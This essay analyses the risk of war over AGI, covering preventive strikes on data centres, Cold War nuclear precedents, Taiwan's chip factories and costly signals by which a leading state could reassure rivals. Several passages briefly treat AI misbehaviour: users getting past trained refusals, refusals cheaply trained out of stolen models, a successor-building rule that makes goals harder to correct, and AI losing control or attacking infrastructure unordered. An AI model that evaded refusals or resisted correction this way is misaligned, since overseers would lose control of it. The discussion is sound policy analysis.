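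Stokes's report shows how quickly such threats attract attention. He recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, makes bombing sound like his recommendation, though he treats it as a last resort. In the article, he says that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option.

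*Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, responded that talk of armed attacks on civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed to CNAS's links with the US government and warned that such ideas might become policy. The commentary doesn't show what Chinese leaders intend to do, but they could use the published American discussion of bombing their data centres to justify protecting those centres or preparing to attack American ones.

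In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes show that a government will attack commercial data centres during a conflict, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a government would start a conflict to stop AI research.

### The American atomic monopoly

The closest historical case of a state with a lead that looked decisive is the United States from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic weapons. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own bomb. The commitment problem gave them a reason to attack first, and some people urged them to. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a campaigner for peace, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about how seriously he meant it, since much of what he said was about threatening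 war to make Stalin accept international control of atomic weapons.

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because it was much weaker than the monopoly suggested. It had about nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty in 1948. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning western Europe, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home. A war would have been long and terrible, and the Americans might not have won.

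American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In 1948 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in the middle of 1953, but the first Soviet test came four years earlier. If analysts had predicted the date of the test correctly, the pressure to attack might have been stronger in 1948 and 1949, because leaders would have expected to lose their advantage soon.

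Calls for preventive war continued after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned his remarks. A few days later President Harry Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. His officials had already rejected the idea in NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy. They thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and they doubted that atomic bombing alone would make the Soviet Union surrender.

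American restraint during the atomic monopoly is evidence that a state with a temporary monopoly will not always use it against a rival. Moral objections seem to have mattered, but nobody can tell whether they would have prevented an attack if one had been easy. A state with AGI might have better weapons than the fifty bombs and slow aircraft the United States had, and could expect to win with far smaller losses. If American leaders held back because their monopoly was not decisive, their restraint is weak evidence of how they would treat a decisive advantage.

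### The plan to stop China's bomb

The United States came closer to a preventive attack in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. China was much weaker than the Soviet Union and could not have retaliated against American cities. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would be reckless and would dominate its neighbours. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

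Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was among the officials who doubted that a Chinese bomb would greatly change the balance of power. He argued that China would still be far weaker than the United States and would have good reason to be cautious. An attack might also miss some of China's nuclear facilities, and China would probably rebuild any that were destroyed.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities. They preferred to let the Chinese test take place, while asking the Soviet Union again about joint action. The Soviet ambassador did not take up the idea. China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October.

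China's first nuclear test showed how poor American intelligence was. Analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it contained enriched uranium. An attack based on their assessment might have missed the most important sites. China then developed a nuclear arsenal without causing the disaster Kennedy had feared.

By 1969 the roles had reversed. During its border conflict with China, the Soviet Union asked how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Washington made its disapproval clear, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

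Governments have attacked nuclear programmes when the target seemed less able to retaliate. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both do, which suggests that they would be more likely to sabotage each other's AI in secret than to bomb it.

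The Chinese case also shows why beliefs about the size of the shift matter. Robert Johnson helped weaken the case for war by arguing that a Chinese bomb would change less than people feared. An official could make the same argument about AGI today, and might be right. But the argument would not persuade anyone who was sure that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody can run a test that settles the question as a nuclear test in the desert did.

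### Taiwan's chip factories

AI makes the existing conflict over Taiwan more dangerous. China claims the island, and RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) reports growing American concern that China may use force or coercion to take it. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's best AI chips there. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rising tensions over Taiwan could have extensive consequences.

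A Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence might see cutting off Taiwan's chips as a way to stop it. American rules already limit China's access to the best chips, so losing TSMC's factories would hurt the United States more than China. China would not need to capture the factories in working order. A blockade could stop the chips from leaving, and even a small war could close the factories, which rely on foreign machines, materials and engineers. A threat by Taiwan to wreck its own factories, which might discourage an invader who hoped to use them, would not discourage one who wanted to keep them from the Americans.

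If new chip supplies were cut off, American developers could still use the chips they already had. Suppose they have a million advanced chips and expect to double that number every year. Without new supplies, they would have half as many as planned after one year and a quarter after two. This could do a lot to prevent an intelligence explosion several years away, but very little to prevent one due in three months. A Chinese leader who wanted to prevent one by cutting off chip supplies from Taiwan would have to act early, when it was least clear whether the Americans would succeed.

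Taiwan's chips give the United States another reason to defend the island. In RAND's crisis exercises, participants who blamed China for a cyberattack wanted to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If each government thinks the other might use force over Taiwan because of AI, military exercises that once looked routine could look like preparations for war.

AI's role in a possible conflict over Taiwan is easy to exaggerate. China has wanted to control Taiwan since 1949 for reasons unrelated to chips, and an invasion would be extremely risky regardless of its effect on American AI. A blockade would also damage Chinese industry, which buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan. A leader who had decided against invasion on those grounds would need to be very worried about superintelligence to change course.

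Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own AI chips, so that a crisis over Taiwan would not cut off its supply. Once the new factories were running, China would have less to gain from attacking Taiwan's. But a chip factory takes years to build, and in the meantime China could see that it was losing its best chance to slow American AI. The United States might also become less willing to fight for Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips, which could make an invasion more attractive to a Chinese government that wanted Taiwan for reasons that predate AI.

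## How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A government that considers attacking a rival's AI project usually fears what the rival would do after succeeding. The rival can lower the risk of an attack by reducing that fear. A policy of restraint aims to do this by showing other states that the rival would not threaten their survival even if it became able to. Patell and Guest have worked out how the United States might pursue such a policy. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other ways to avoid war, not that it is the best one.

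"Restraint" has another meaning in American foreign policy. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen recommend restraint, meaning fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. A country could follow this advice by bringing its troops home and still frighten its rivals by building AI weapons that could disarm them.

### Why promises are weak

States often keep promises because breaking them would lose them trade, allies or reputation. Patell and Guest give two reasons why this might not hold for a state with a decisive strategic advantage. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that matters today may matter little to a state that has become far stronger. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3.3 per cent of the yearly output of a $30 trillion economy. If AI made that economy grow by 30 per cent a year for ten years,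 the same fine would be about 0.24 per cent of its yearly output.

The other reason is the type shift problem, which is that leaders and their aims change over time. The United States promised to limit its missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, then withdrew in 2002 under President George W. Bush. The officials who signed the treaty may have been sincere. Having so much power may also change the people who hold it, and rivals have no past behaviour to judge by because no official has ever held a decisive strategic advantage.

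Patell and Guest calculate how much of this doubt a rival can tolerate. If the rival would lose c by going to war and V by being destroyed, it should refrain from attacking only while the chance that the leading state turns aggressive is no more than c/V. With invented values of 20 for c and 200 for V, the limit is 10 per cent. Suppose the United States will hold three presidential elections before it gains its advantage, and each has a 4 per cent chance of making the country permanently aggressive. The combined chance is about 11.5 per cent, so China would attack even if it were certain that the current president meant no harm.

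This calculation assumes that an aggressive successor would break the promise. A heavy enough penalty would deter even that successor, so rivals could trust the promise whoever won the elections. Reassuring them therefore depends largely on whether a state can arrange such a penalty.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can make its assurances more believable by attaching a cost to them. The political scientist Kai Quek distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, according to when the government incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes the amount. Patell and Guest test each kind in a simple game. The leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader may send a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

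In the following version, which uses invented numbers, a war would leave the leader 20 points worse off. An aggressive leader would gain 100 points from using its advantage against the rival, and a restrained leader would gain nothing. The rival attacks unless it sees the signal.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Could an aggressive leader send it and still use its advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
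| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Yes, if the penalty is below 100 |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | One large gift to a global health fund | Yes, at any price a restrained leader would pay |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Yearly gifts to the same fund | Yes, at any price a restrained leader would pay |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the money by behaving well | A deposit held by another country | Yes, if the deposit is worth less than 100 |

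A government ties its hands when it increases the penalty it would face for breaking a promise. It might publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments would punish it if it broke the pledge. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by breaking it. If the penalty were 50, the leader would make the pledge, wait until it was safe and then break it for a net gain of 50. If the penalty were 100 or more, the leader would have no reason to break it, and the rival could rely on the pledge without knowing whether the leader was aggressive.

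An aggressive leader would refuse to make the pledge, and so reveal that it is aggressive, only in unusual conditions. The penalty would have to be at least 120, and the leader would have to fear war no more than it feared leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up.

Penalties that large are hard to arrange. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant state could ignore them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a leading state might prefer growing rich in peace to ruling a world that hated it. They doubt this would be enough by itself.

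Sunk costs can be informative in an ordinary crisis. Mobilising troops is expensive, so a government that does it probably cares about the outcome. But sunk costs fail as a sign of restraint, because an aggressive leader gains more from avoiding an attack than a restrained one does. In the example, a restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, since that is what the war would cost it. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to win 100. If the rival demanded a payment of 50, only the aggressive leader would pay.

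Sunk costs might still make a pledge slightly more credible, since voters may dislike a broken promise more if they have already paid for it.

Instalment costs have the same flaw. Quek's example is a nuclear base in an allied country, which shows a lasting will to defend the ally because it needs money every year. Regular payments would not settle the worry about changing leaders, even if the rival saw each new government continue them, because an aggressive government would also continue them until it was ready to use its advantage. It could then stop paying, so the signal would cost it even less than in Patell and Guest's model.

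Reducible costs are costs that a government recovers if it later acts as it said it would. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters to show that it is willing to fight. The shelters are expensive, but they save lives if war comes. To show restraint, a state would need a cost that it recovers by staying peaceful. If it left assets worth 100 with another country and lost them by attacking, even an aggressive leader would gain nothing from an attack. The deposit has to be as large as the penalty for a broken pledge, but it doesn't rely on anyone being willing to punish the leader afterwards.

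### Removing the ability to dominate

A state could go further and make itself unable to destroy its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A rival that was sure of this guarantee would not have to worry about the leading state's motives or who wins that state's next election. The leading state could provide the guarantee by building AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. Alternatively, it could build AI that has these abilities but always refuses to use them to threaten another country's survival, even on its own government's orders.

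Nobody knows how to reliably keep dangerous abilities out of an AI system or make the system refuse to use them. Dangerous abilities tend to develop along with useful ones, so developers would have to find and suppress the dangerous ones. Users have also often got AI systems to do things that developers had trained them to refuse.

Even if the guarantee worked, rivals would have to believe that the AI systems they know about are harmless. Anyone who has a model's files can cheaply train away its refusals, so a rival would need to keep checking the copies that the leading state's armed forces use. The leading state would resist, because inspectors might learn how to build equally good systems.

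The rival would also have to believe that the leading state has no other systems. If inspectors found no secret data centre, that would not prove that none exists. To rule out a hidden project, they might have to track most of the advanced chips in the country.

A leading state would find it harder to reassure rivals about ordinary research. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still invent cheaper rockets and better sensors, which human engineers could then turn into missile defences. Pimpale's route to a disarming strike depends mostly on cheaper engineering of this kind. A guarantee that ruled this out would have to block much of the research that makes AI worth having.

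The AI might also help to build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which an AI would help to develop a new system only if that system followed the rule too. They see serious dangers in this, because people may need to correct an AI's goals to keep it safe, and the rule would deliberately make that harder. A foolish or malicious principle written into the first system would be just as hard to remove.

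### Diplomacy

Patell and Guest think several weaker measures together might reassure rivals even if no single one could. Diplomacy is the easiest to start because it already exists. Rivals can learn something about a government's aims from regular talks, which also help the leading state find out whether its rivals believe it. Each new administration can renew the assurances of the last. But a government gives nothing up by offering a private assurance, so rivals have little reason to rely on it.

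The United States has recently made some of its assurances public. In the National Defense Strategy of 23 January 2026, the Pentagon told China that its goal "is not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". It had given almost the same assurance a month earlier in its annual report to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’*. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* notes that American officials had said similar things to Chinese counterparts in private, but that recent strategies had not included them. A scholar at the China Institute of International Studies saw a "significant softening" of American rhetoric but no sign that Washington had given up containing China.

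Chinese officials can compare these assurances with other American statements and plans. Two weeks before the defence strategy came out, the Department of War (2026) (the Pentagon's new name) issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June memorandum about military AI, the White House promised "technological overmatch against every adversary". In December, Vincent (2026) reported on plans for a new military command in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The assurances could still be true, since a country can want the best weapons without wanting to destroy anyone, but a cautious rival will probably pay more attention to the weapons than to the assurances.

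A leading state could support its promises with actions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and suggests that the United States also show restraint in using new AI capabilities. A state's behavior with a moderate advantage is better evidence of its intentions than its behavior with none, though an aggressive state could hold back until its advantage was decisive.

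### Rules for AI systems and chips

Developers already write model specifications that set out how they want an AI to behave, then train it to follow them, with imperfect results. Patell and Guest suggest that these specifications include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States promised in the United Nations Charter. A developer could add such a clause quickly.

The American government is moving in the opposite direction. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered its officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic would not allow the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that decision two to one on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain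 Risk Designation*. A month earlier, a judge in California had sided with Anthropic in a separate case about wider restrictions on the company.

The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, so a clause about sovereignty might have some effect. But the case also shows that a government can exclude a model whose limits it dislikes and use another. Since the government's complaint is about limits that companies impose, it could write the clause itself, but it could then also delete it. Patell and Guest propose making deletion harder through audits, public procedures for changing the specification, and tight control over who may use a version without the clause.

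Limits built into AI chips would be harder to remove secretly. Researchers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms that would enforce agreed rules on how the chips are used. These are speculative, and their designers think they may take several more years to develop. They would also do little about the results of ordinary research.

American policy is also an obstacle. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change military AI without permission. A limit that a foreign country could enforce on American military systems would break that rule.

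### Checks inside government

A state could also make it harder for its own leaders to order an attack. The United States has institutions for this, which Patell and Guest want to strengthen. A president could appoint people with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty. Congress could demand more information about special access programmes, which protect the most secret weapons. The Pentagon can "waive" normal reporting for some of these programmes, so that only a few members of Congress and their staff hear the details. Patell and Guest would forbid such waivers for weapons developed with AI.

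Congress could also take back some of its power over war. Presidents have ordered air strikes without its approval several times, including in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before significant armed conflicts, which it defined partly as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. A disarming strike with AI weapons might involve no soldiers and end within a day, so a new law would need a different definition. It would also have to cover secret operations, because a president can sometimes tell only eight congressional leaders about them, or report them afterwards.

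These checks would make an attack politically riskier and give its opponents a chance to object. They would be less effective if Congress wanted the attack as much as the president did.

Foreign governments may not know a leading state's internal rules. The Pentagon revised its rules for choosing targets in April 2026 but did not announce the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official said a human is always involved in critical decisions. Chinese planners who relied on the last public version, from 2018, would have missed the change.

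Trump has also ordered a new version of a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The Pentagon could use the revision to rule out surprise attacks meant to prevent retaliation. But Patell and Guest warn that such changes can backfire, because new rules for powerful AI weapons may lead rivals to think that the United States is about to have them.

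### Deposits and locked weapons

Escrow, a deposit held by a third party, is the clearest example of a reducible cost. No great power has used it to promise restraint with AI, and it would be far outside normal security policy. Deciding when to return the leading state's deposit is hard, because if repayment came on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait for the money and attack the next day.

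Patell and Guest's best proposal is for the United States to deposit many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. It would never need to take them back, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. A rival that expected to catch up in a few years might accept a deposit that lasted only until then.

The deposit would also have to be worth more to an aggressive government than everything it hoped to gain, and economic growth could make the deposit trivial. To prevent this, the deposit could increase as the economy grew, or include things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. The leading state might also take its deposit back by force. But it would have to do so at the moment it attacked its rival, before the host had time to destroy the chips, which would be harder than attacking the rival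 alone.

"Active shields", weapons that would work only after an enemy attacked, are also speculative. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, or rivals would worry about the rest. Both sides would also try to fool them. The owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

A weapon that checks only its own location would be harder to fool. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. But that missile couldn't be used to retaliate either, so a country that locked all its missiles this way would lose its nuclear deterrent. The idea suits weapons that a country doesn't need for retaliation.

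Another proposal would automatically shut down important American data centres or weapons if the United States struck first. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism against Iran in 2025. The United States had left the agreement in 2018 and faced no automatic penalty, so the precedent offers little evidence on whether such a mechanism could bind the stronger side. A false alarm could also trigger the shutdown and leave the United States defenceless.

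### How much reassurance is enough

Weaker measures may be enough to reassure a rival that doubts the leading state will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose again that China should hold back while it sees no more than a 10 per cent chance of destruction. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, American measures have to bring the chance of abuse down to 10 per cent. Now suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 40 per cent chance that the United States is on course to gain it. China then sees only a 20 per cent chance of an American advantage, so the measures need only bring the chance of abuse down to 50 per cent.

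Uncertainty about American motives helps in the same way. A Chinese leader who thinks the chance of abuse is 55 per cent needs little persuading in the second case, and new laws and regular talks might be enough.

If AI progress continued, rivals would have less reason to doubt that the leading state would gain a decisive advantage. If China came to think that the United States was 80 per cent likely to gain it, the measures to reassure China would have to bring the chance of abuse down to 12.5 per cent. A government that relied on rivals' doubts to help reassure them would therefore have to strengthen its commitments as its AI improved, when it might be least willing to.

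Mazarr is more optimistic because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would bring absolute power. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect to fall decisively behind soon. If he is right, modest measures could be enough for many years, but a sudden breakthrough would leave little time to agree on stronger ones.

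### Objections to restraint

Some critics oppose any concessions to China. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, says the United States has been far too slow to recognise China's aims. NIPP (2026) calls the defence strategy's hope of a decent peace, on terms China could accept, "without substance". The Lowy Institute's *Despite US offer, no “stable peace” with China* predicts that Beijing will take the strategy's friendly tone as an admission of weakness.

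Patell and Guest answer that the United States would itself benefit from restraint, because a war with China would be terrible even if the United States won. The United States would give up only the ability to destroy its rivals, which is worth little to a country that doesn't want to destroy them. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace, even though this reduced its chance of winning a nuclear war. Their argument is good for narrow promises but weaker for broad ones, such as a ban on all first strikes, which might also limit how the United States could defend its allies. And once rivals saw that the United States could bind itself, they might threaten it to get further promises.

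Another objection is that companies, not the government, are building the most powerful AI. Patell and Guest reply that the government can buy what companies make. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and by May 2026 it had agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. Rivals may also assume that the companies serve the state, as Chinese military researchers did after AlphaGo. Still, laws about war powers would not restrain a company that used its own AI to seize power, so a rival that feared this would need other reassurance.

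The most serious objection is that rivals will not believe the reassurances. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but it would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two never agreed. Patell and Guest hope that partial reassurance will be enough to prevent a war. That is reasonable while rivals have doubts, but it is untested, and the United States might not discover that its measures had failed until an attack began.

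### Sharing the benefits

A leading state could also give its rivals a share of what AI produces. If American AI helped cure diseases, China would benefit too, and diplomats could point to this as a reason to let the work continue. A rival that gained a lot from peaceful relations would have more to lose from war. In the earlier formula, if its loss from war rose from 20 to 40, the chance of aggression it could tolerate would double to 20 per cent.

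Sharing the benefits of AI would reassure a rival more if the leading state could not withdraw them later. Nobody can take back a vaccine once other countries know how to make it, but a company can cut off access to an AI service in a day. After years of export controls on chips, Chinese officials would probably expect to be cut off. Handing over chips or a copy of the model would be more convincing, but it would also make the rival stronger. Under the American Atoms for Peace programme, announced in 1953, countries shared nuclear technology for peaceful uses. India later made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States.

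Sharing the wealth from AI would ease rivals' fear of being left poor more than their fear of being conquered. A rich country without a nuclear deterrent still couldn't defend itself against the leading state.

### Keeping rivals close

Deliberately keeping capabilities balanced would prevent anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It would also avoid the commitment problem, because no state would become strong enough to break its promises safely. Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve such a balance, and Mazarr wants each country to invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. To maintain the balance, the leader could slow down, sell its rival more chips or let its rival use better models. Hardware guarantees, if they worked, could also cap the lead.

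If a disarming strike takes years to prepare, as Pimpale expects, a rival a few months behind in AI would probably have time to respond without catching up first, unless an intelligence explosion greatly widened the gap.

The leader would lose profits and influence by maintaining this balance, and the rival might use the help to overtake it. More countries would have AI that terrorists could steal or that its owners could lose control of. States could also be more reckless in a closer race, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, although Stafford and colleagues found that a closer race can be safer if the trailing state would otherwise take big risks to catch up.

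The Pentagon aims at dominance in its AI strategy, but in its 2026 defence strategy it described its aim in the Indo-Pacific as a "balance of power" (reported in The Washington Times, 2026). The United States could keep its lead in AI and still leave its rivals able to retaliate, for example by limiting the number of interceptors it puts in space. Rivals could count interceptors in orbit much more easily than they could inspect an AI model. The United States would have to accept that some missiles would get through in a nuclear war, as it does today.

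## Which policies make sense while the answer is unknown

A government has to choose its AI policy before anyone knows whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. It can compare policies by how each would turn out in three cases. In the impossible case, no lead in AI can become decisive, because nuclear deterrence or the spread of technology always prevents it. In the slow case, a lead can become decisive, but only after years of building satellites, interceptors and factories in view of rivals. In the fast case, an intelligence explosion can make a lead decisive within months.

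| Policy | Impossible case | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing to widen a lead | Adds accidents and hostility for an ordinary advantage | Leaves rivals time to respond or attack | Could end in victory, defeat or loss of control |
| Resilience | Reduces harm from accidents, crime and terrorism | Buys time to counter a rival's new weapons | Helps, but may not be enough |
| Verified limits on all leading states | Delay some benefits | Work best, because inspectors have time | Matter most, but cheating is most dangerous |
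| Forgoing superintelligence alone | Gives up some benefits | Leaves time to change course | Could leave the country defenceless |

None of these policies is best in every case. Racing makes sense mainly in the fast case, while a government that forgoes superintelligence on its own is counting on that case being wrong. Resilience comes closest to being useful in all of them.

### Keeping a lead

A lead in AI is useful even if nobody can ever dominate the world, because a country is safer when its AI finds flaws in its software before attackers do. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called such a lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

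A country can lead in one kind of AI and trail in another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, imagines an American model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while Chinese systems run in more factories and hospitals. He wants anyone who warns about a Chinese lead to say which ability they mean, whether it would defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it would outlast the next model release. A Chinese system that could break into American weapons undetected would be a serious danger, whatever China's place in general rankings. A government that asked these questions might spend less on general superiority and more on closing particular gaps.

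In the slow case, a large lead also gives rivals a reason to act before that lead becomes permanent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort. A country that wants to keep its lead therefore needs a way to reassure its rivals, such as the costly signals that Patell and Guest examine.

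Suppose, for illustration, that the fast case has a 20 per cent chance of being true. If it is true and the United States races, it reaches superintelligence first 60 per cent of the time, and the winner keeps control 70 per cent of the time. At a steadier pace, those figures are 40 and 85 per cent. Racing then cuts the chance of a Chinese victory from 10.2 to 5.6 per cent, but raises the chance that somebody loses control from 3 to 6 per cent. A government would race if it mainly feared defeat, but not if it thought losing control was far worse. Racing would gain it little in the other 80 per cent of cases.

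### Going faster to end the uncertainty

In RAND's collection of papers on the AGI race, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make war less likely. She thinks the main danger is a long "pre-AGI zone", in which governments don't know their rivals' capabilities or intentions and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race could give them consistent expectations and a shared understanding of the risks. AGI might then help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

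Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. He forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers, and will also make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier. He says companies already neglect safety and security because they are competing, and expects the consequences to get worse as AI improves.

Faster AI development shortens the uncertain period but may make each year of it more dangerous. If the period lasts ten years and the chance of war is 2 per cent each year, the total chance of war is about 18 per cent. If faster development cuts the period to five years, the total falls to about 10 per cent. But if haste also doubles the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the total is again about 18 per cent, and the world has less time to prepare for AGI.

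Kreps's proposal works best if a decisive advantage is impossible, because the arrival of AGI would then show everyone that their fears were exaggerated. If the advantage comes fast, the uncertainty might end only when one state had won. Transparency is the part of her proposal that helps in every case, and it doesn't require speed. RAND's editors ask whether competition makes transparency less likely, and a government that thought it was in a decisive race would have reasons for secrecy.

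### Resilience

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think an all-out race, driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, would seriously endanger the United States. Their strategy is to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible. The strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it.

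This approach doesn't depend on knowing how close China is to AGI. A rival has less reason to attack an industry that would quickly recover, and a government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first.

Resilience also helps when the attacker is unknown. In his paper for RAND's collection, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects: protect the projects, threaten to retaliate, or offer rewards that make peace more attractive. Threats are weak against sabotage, hacking or assassination if the victim can't tell who was responsible, but a backup data centre is useful no matter who cut off the power to the first one.

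In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to mutual assured AI malfunction. It centres on resilience, supported by three other policies: restraint towards rivals, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and better intelligence. He wants American spies to follow AI projects abroad, detect misuse and loss of control, and identify the source of attacks. He expects this work to become more important than reporting on foreign armed forces.

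Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side could retaliate after any first strike, and he wants the United States to keep a similar ability in an age of advanced AI. His proposals include dispersing and hiding AI facilities, greatly improving cybersecurity, and training people to keep working when computer systems fail.

If superintelligence arrived as gradually as Mazarr expects, the main danger would be a series of separate disasters, such as a small group making a lethal pathogen or an AI system attacking infrastructure without orders. Few of these would come from another great power, and none would allow one country to dominate the rest. James Fearon, who doubts that AGI will overturn nuclear deterrence, also worries more about individuals and small groups getting weapons of mass destruction. If they are right, a government that builds resilience in case a decisive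 advantage is possible will benefit even if it isn't.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because companies are adding unpredictable software agents to already complicated systems. In a survey he cites, only one in five firms said they had a mature way of governing these agents. The benefit left after a country has paid for the damage is what matters to it over time.

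For example, suppose one country gets advanced AI worth 100 a year but loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse. A second country gets the same AI two years later and loses only 20 a year. After eight years, each has gained 480, and from then on the second country is ahead. This comparison holds in the impossible case and probably in the slow one. In the fast case, the first country might use its two-year lead to stop the second from ever catching up.

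Some forms of resilience can frighten rivals. Large missile defences might let a country escape retaliation, which is why the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited them. Better hospitals, software repairs and protected submarines don't have this drawback.

### Why limits are hard to verify

Rivals could remove much of the danger by agreeing not to build the most powerful systems, if each could check that the others complied. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another paper from the RAND collection, explain why checking is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear technology has few uses and needs facilities that outsiders can recognise. An inspector can count missile silos without learning much else about the country. Civilian and military AI are often the same, so an inspector ruling out military work might have to see a company's models and its customers' data. Allowing this would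 expose a government's military and economic secrets to its main rival.

Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" of arms control. They propose that states focus on making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by agreeing on special hardware, watermarks or safety procedures. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce the standards. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, help them meet the standards and exclude companies that refused.

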